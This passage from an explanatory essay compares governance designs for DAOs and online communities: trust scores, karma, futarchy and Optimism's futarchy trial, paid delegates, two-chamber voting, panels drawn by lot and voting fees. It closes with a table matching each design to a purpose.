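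Other flaws affect honest users. Trust depends on the ratio between two users' tips, so someone who always tips 42 satoshis earns half as much trust from people who tip 21 as from people who tip 42, even if they all agree about everything. The calculation also appears to use a person's whole history, which makes an old reputation hard to lose or repair. ed-kung suggests counting only a fixed number of recent actions.

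### Personal scores and karma

EigenKarma, a prototype built by volunteers, gives each reader a separate set of scores instead of relying on seed users chosen by the site. When a reader upvotes someone, that person gains some weight in the reader's scores, and the people that person has upvoted gain a little. A million upvotes from fake accounts would not make a writer any more visible to readers who trust none of those accounts.

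Newcomers struggle under this system because nobody trusts them yet. It also reveals private opinions, because anyone can open a new account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusts. Personal scores can sort posts for each reader but can't settle a common decision, since 100 members would get 100 different results. To use them for grants, a group would first have to agree whose scores to use.

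LessWrong, the discussion site that planned a quadratic vote on its best posts, has a single score for everyone. Users earn karma when others upvote their writing, and their votes count for more as their karma grows. One critic on the site argued that this teaches readers to assume that well-known writers are right. The posts those writers favour rise to the top, and even readers who hide the scores know that everyone else can see them.

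Defenders replied that new writers were still joining, earning karma and changing the site for the better. They wanted people who had shown good judgement to have more say than strangers. One added that the critic had not shown that high-karma users judged posts any worse, or that their votes were burying good work by outsiders. The person who believes they first proposed weighted votes for LessWrong came to see the objection as a big drawback, though perhaps not one that outweighs the benefits.

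Neither side had measured the effect. The site could compare rankings with and without the extra weight to see which better matches its later reviews of the year's best posts, though the test would be imperfect because many of the same people vote in the reviews. Karma measures how much readers liked someone's past writing, which is only loosely related to the accuracy that would justify extra weight on a question of fact.

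### How futarchy works

Futarchy bases decisions on forecasts. Its inventor, the economist Robin Hanson, summed it up as "vote on values but bet on beliefs" (Weidener and Shilina, *Futarchy in decentralized science*). Members first choose a measure of success. For each proposal, the software then opens two markets, one to forecast the measure if the proposal passes and the other to forecast it if the proposal fails. The proposal passes if the first forecast is better, and the software cancels all trades in the market for the outcome that didn't happen.

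Many DAOs use the price of their own token as the measure. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a DAO that is running out of money because it pays its users too much. A member proposes cutting the payments by 70 percent. The pass threshold is 3 percent, so the proposal passes if the token trades at $1.05 in the "pass" market and $1.00 in the "fail" market. The DAO doesn't count how many tokens each side holds, and a trader who pushes the price the wrong way gives other traders a chance to profit.

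Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported in October 2026 that such markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. That is less than 1 percent of the $8 billion that Bennett and colleagues count in the treasuries of major DAOs. An earlier Galaxy report, *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, found 1,648 different participants in four decisions at one DAO, Sanctum. Some may have taken part in the hope of receiving free tokens. Participation was low at other DAOs, some of which still held ordinary votes alongside the markets.

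### Optimism's contest

In 2025 Optimism compared futarchy with its Grants Council, a committee that awards grants. Each method chose five of 22 projects, and each winner received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The measure was the growth in a project's deposits across Optimism's family of networks over 84 days. The futarchy traders used play money. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, leaving 430 forecasters.

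Deposits in the futarchy group's projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place. Futarchy also chose the worst performer. Its forecasters expected the five winners to add about $239 million in deposits, but by one commenter's count those projects added about $31 million. The forecasters expected Rocket Pool, their favourite, to add $59 million, but it stayed at zero.

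The comparison was unfair to the council in one respect. Some of those involved complained that they had received little more than a list of names, whereas the council normally examines detailed plans. A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, found that growth before the contest, rather than the grants, seemed to explain the later growth. The trial shows that futarchy can produce a sensible shortlist, but with only three projects unique to each group, it does not show that futarchy beats a committee.

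Weidener and Shilina report that futarchy would have led to the same decision in every past case they examined at VitaDAO, which funds medical research. But they estimated the outcomes themselves instead of running markets, and they already knew how the DAO had voted, so the agreement is very weak evidence.

### Buying a forecast

Suppose the community of 100 uses futarchy with a 2 percent threshold, and its 1,990 tokens are worth $10 each. The large holder proposes to pay himself $1,990 from the fund, which would reduce the value of each token to $9. To win, he has to hold the price in the "pass" market at $10.20, so he loses $1.20 on every token that others sell him there. The payment gains him $990 after subtracting the loss in value of his own tokens. He therefore profits if the others sell him fewer than 825 of their 990 tokens.

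If the small holders are paying attention, they will sell him $9 tokens for $10.20. If only 5 percent of them are paying attention, he gets the money for almost nothing. If the proposal fails, the software cancels his trades and he loses only the submission fee.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives a similar example in which a proposer spends $400,000 propping up the price and collects $1 million. Outsiders can make this more expensive by selling borrowed tokens, but they risk a loss if the proposal is good. One respondent called the problem more theoretical than practical, because a DAO that approved one such payment would look likely to approve others, so holders would sell at much lower prices in the "pass" market. The author answered that each proposal faces the same test, so one bad decision need not lead to another.

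The best-known attempt at manipulation failed. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, which is based on an interview with the founders of the futarchy platform MetaDAO, a trader spent $250,000 trying to buy $50,000 worth of its tokens below the market price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that research on ordinary prediction markets has largely concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate, but the paper also identifies likely manipulators who took money from other traders. In some markets that make decisions, a fully informed trader can profit by causing a worse choice, according to a proof by Othman and Sandholm cited in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026).

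Prices can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. Suppose a DAO may spend $600,000 on a campaign that would be worth $1.2 million if a big exchange joined and $100,000 if it didn't. The chance that it will join is 20 percent, so the DAO should expect to lose $280,000. But if the news will arrive before the market closes, traders know that the proposal is most likely to pass when the exchange has joined. The "pass" price therefore mostly reflects that case, and it can be high enough for the campaign to be approved before anyone knows whether the exchange will join. Deciding some proposals at random would fix this, but few DAOs would accept it. A reviewer could reject vague or abusive proposals instead, but then the group has to trust the reviewer.

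### Paying representatives for good information

Delegates need time to research proposals, and leaving that work unpaid favours people who can do without the income. Cardano, a blockchain whose holders delegate votes to representatives, does not pay those representatives directly. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) warns that this may leave the job to large holders and people whose employers have an interest in the result.

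A salary alone doesn't give a representative a reason to use what she has learned when she votes. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) compares two ways of dividing a fixed budget among representatives. In its model, representatives care only about pay and the cost of research, and better-informed ones attract more delegated votes. Proportional sharing pays every representative according to voting weight, however they vote. The conditional rule divides the budget among the winning side only, and only if that side includes a majority of the representatives. A representative with 60 percent of the voting weight who alone outvotes four others therefore gets nothing.

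If equally informed colleagues vote honestly, the winning side is more likely to be right than wrong. A representative who wants to be paid should therefore vote for whatever she believes is right. In an example with three representatives and a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad, the conditional rule can also encourage more research. This raises the share of the time that each representative is right from 77 to 82 percent, and that the majority is right from 86 to 91 percent.

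However, the same rule lets everyone vote yes regardless of the facts and still be paid. UMA's rewards for siding with the winning answer have this weakness too. In the example, the representatives would even prefer the less accurate outcome, since they get the same pay for less work. A fixed budget also buys little research when many people share it equally. With 101 representatives instead of three, the majority could be right at most about 60 percent of the time. A small committee is better but easier to bribe. The model also leaves out anyone who cares more about the result than about the pay. Rich holders still decide who has the most weight, because they delegate the most tokens.

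### Two chambers

A group can also require proposals to pass two votes, one counted by tokens and one by people. In the community of 100, the small holders could then stop the large holder's payment to himself, but he could still block anything the other 99 wanted. Requiring both votes protects each side from the other, but it makes every change harder to pass. The vote by people also needs an identity check.

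Optimism tried a two-chamber system for several years, with a Token House that voted by tokens and a Citizens' House that gave each member one vote. Optimism's *Citizens House* says that one purpose of the second chamber was to protect against a captured Token House, and that citizens could veto changes to the network's software. By the time it was written, the citizens represented blockchains, applications and ordinary users.

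In 2026 the foundation behind Optimism paused the Citizens' House indefinitely. Optimism's *Governance Update #12* describes participation as "low and decreasing" and suggests that members had less to fear from bad decisions because they were freer to refuse upgrades. The foundation also planned to ask for control of the treasury. One member asked what would now prevent capture by the wealthy.

The members may also have stayed away because they had little power. In getty.gfxlabs.eth's *Petition*, a delegate complained that neither house could execute code and that both relied on the foundation even to create proposals. Optimism's experience is therefore better evidence about turnout than about whether a second chamber can stop a rich majority.

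### Panels drawn by lot

A randomly chosen panel can study a question on everyone's behalf. Each member of a 13-person panel is much more likely to decide the result than a voter among thousands, and the group can afford to pay the members for their time. If the community of 100 draws 13 people by lot, the large holder has a 13 percent chance of a seat and at most one vote.

Blockchains usually draw committees differently. *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain* (2019) describes committees that approve new blocks, with members selected in proportion to the money they have deposited. If the community drew each of the 13 seats in proportion to coins held and let one person hold several seats, the large holder would have a majority on slightly more than half of the panels. The other holders would still be better off than under token voting, where he always wins.

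Small panels can misrepresent the group. If 60 percent of a large community opposes a proposal, a majority of a 13-person panel will support it about 23 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a panel of 101. A briber who knows the names also has to pay only seven of the 13 members, so organisers should keep the names secret until the panel has decided. The panel also needs a clear mandate. Swissinfo reports that in February 2026 Geneva cancelled a citizens' assembly drawn by lot, after years of preparation, because a majority in the cantonal parliament opposed it.

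### The same fee for everyone

A group can also charge everybody the same small fee for one vote, much as a forum can charge for posts to deter spam. The fees can fund the count, but without an identity check, anyone can buy extra votes by paying the fee again.

Even a small fee burdens the poor more. In the community of 100, one coin is a tenth of a small holder's wealth and a thousandth of the large holder's. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* found that voters at Compound paid an average of $7.88 per proposal in transaction fees. At that rate, someone with $100 worth of tokens would spend more than their entire holding on 13 votes. A refundable deposit is fairer, and a group that already knows who its members are may not need to charge at all.

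### Matching the design to the purpose

The table assumes that the group has already decided whether wealth should count.

| Purpose | Design | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Owners set long-term policy for their own asset | Vote escrow | Few intermediaries that resell locked votes |
| Members choose among many small grants | Conviction voting | A spending cap and a way to object |
| Readers rank posts | Trust scores | Well-chosen seed users and a separate date for each vote |
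| A DAO compares plans with a measurable result | Futarchy | Real money, attentive traders and a trusted reviewer |
| Holders face technical proposals that few have time to read | A small group of paid representatives | Rewards for accuracy and protection against bribes |
| A decision affects both owners and users | Two chambers | Verified members with real power who turn out to vote |
| Members need a careful answer to one difficult question | A panel drawn by lot | A list of real people and a clear mandate |
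| Known members hold a routine vote | One vote each, with a small deposit if spam is a problem | An identity check and a deposit that everyone can afford |
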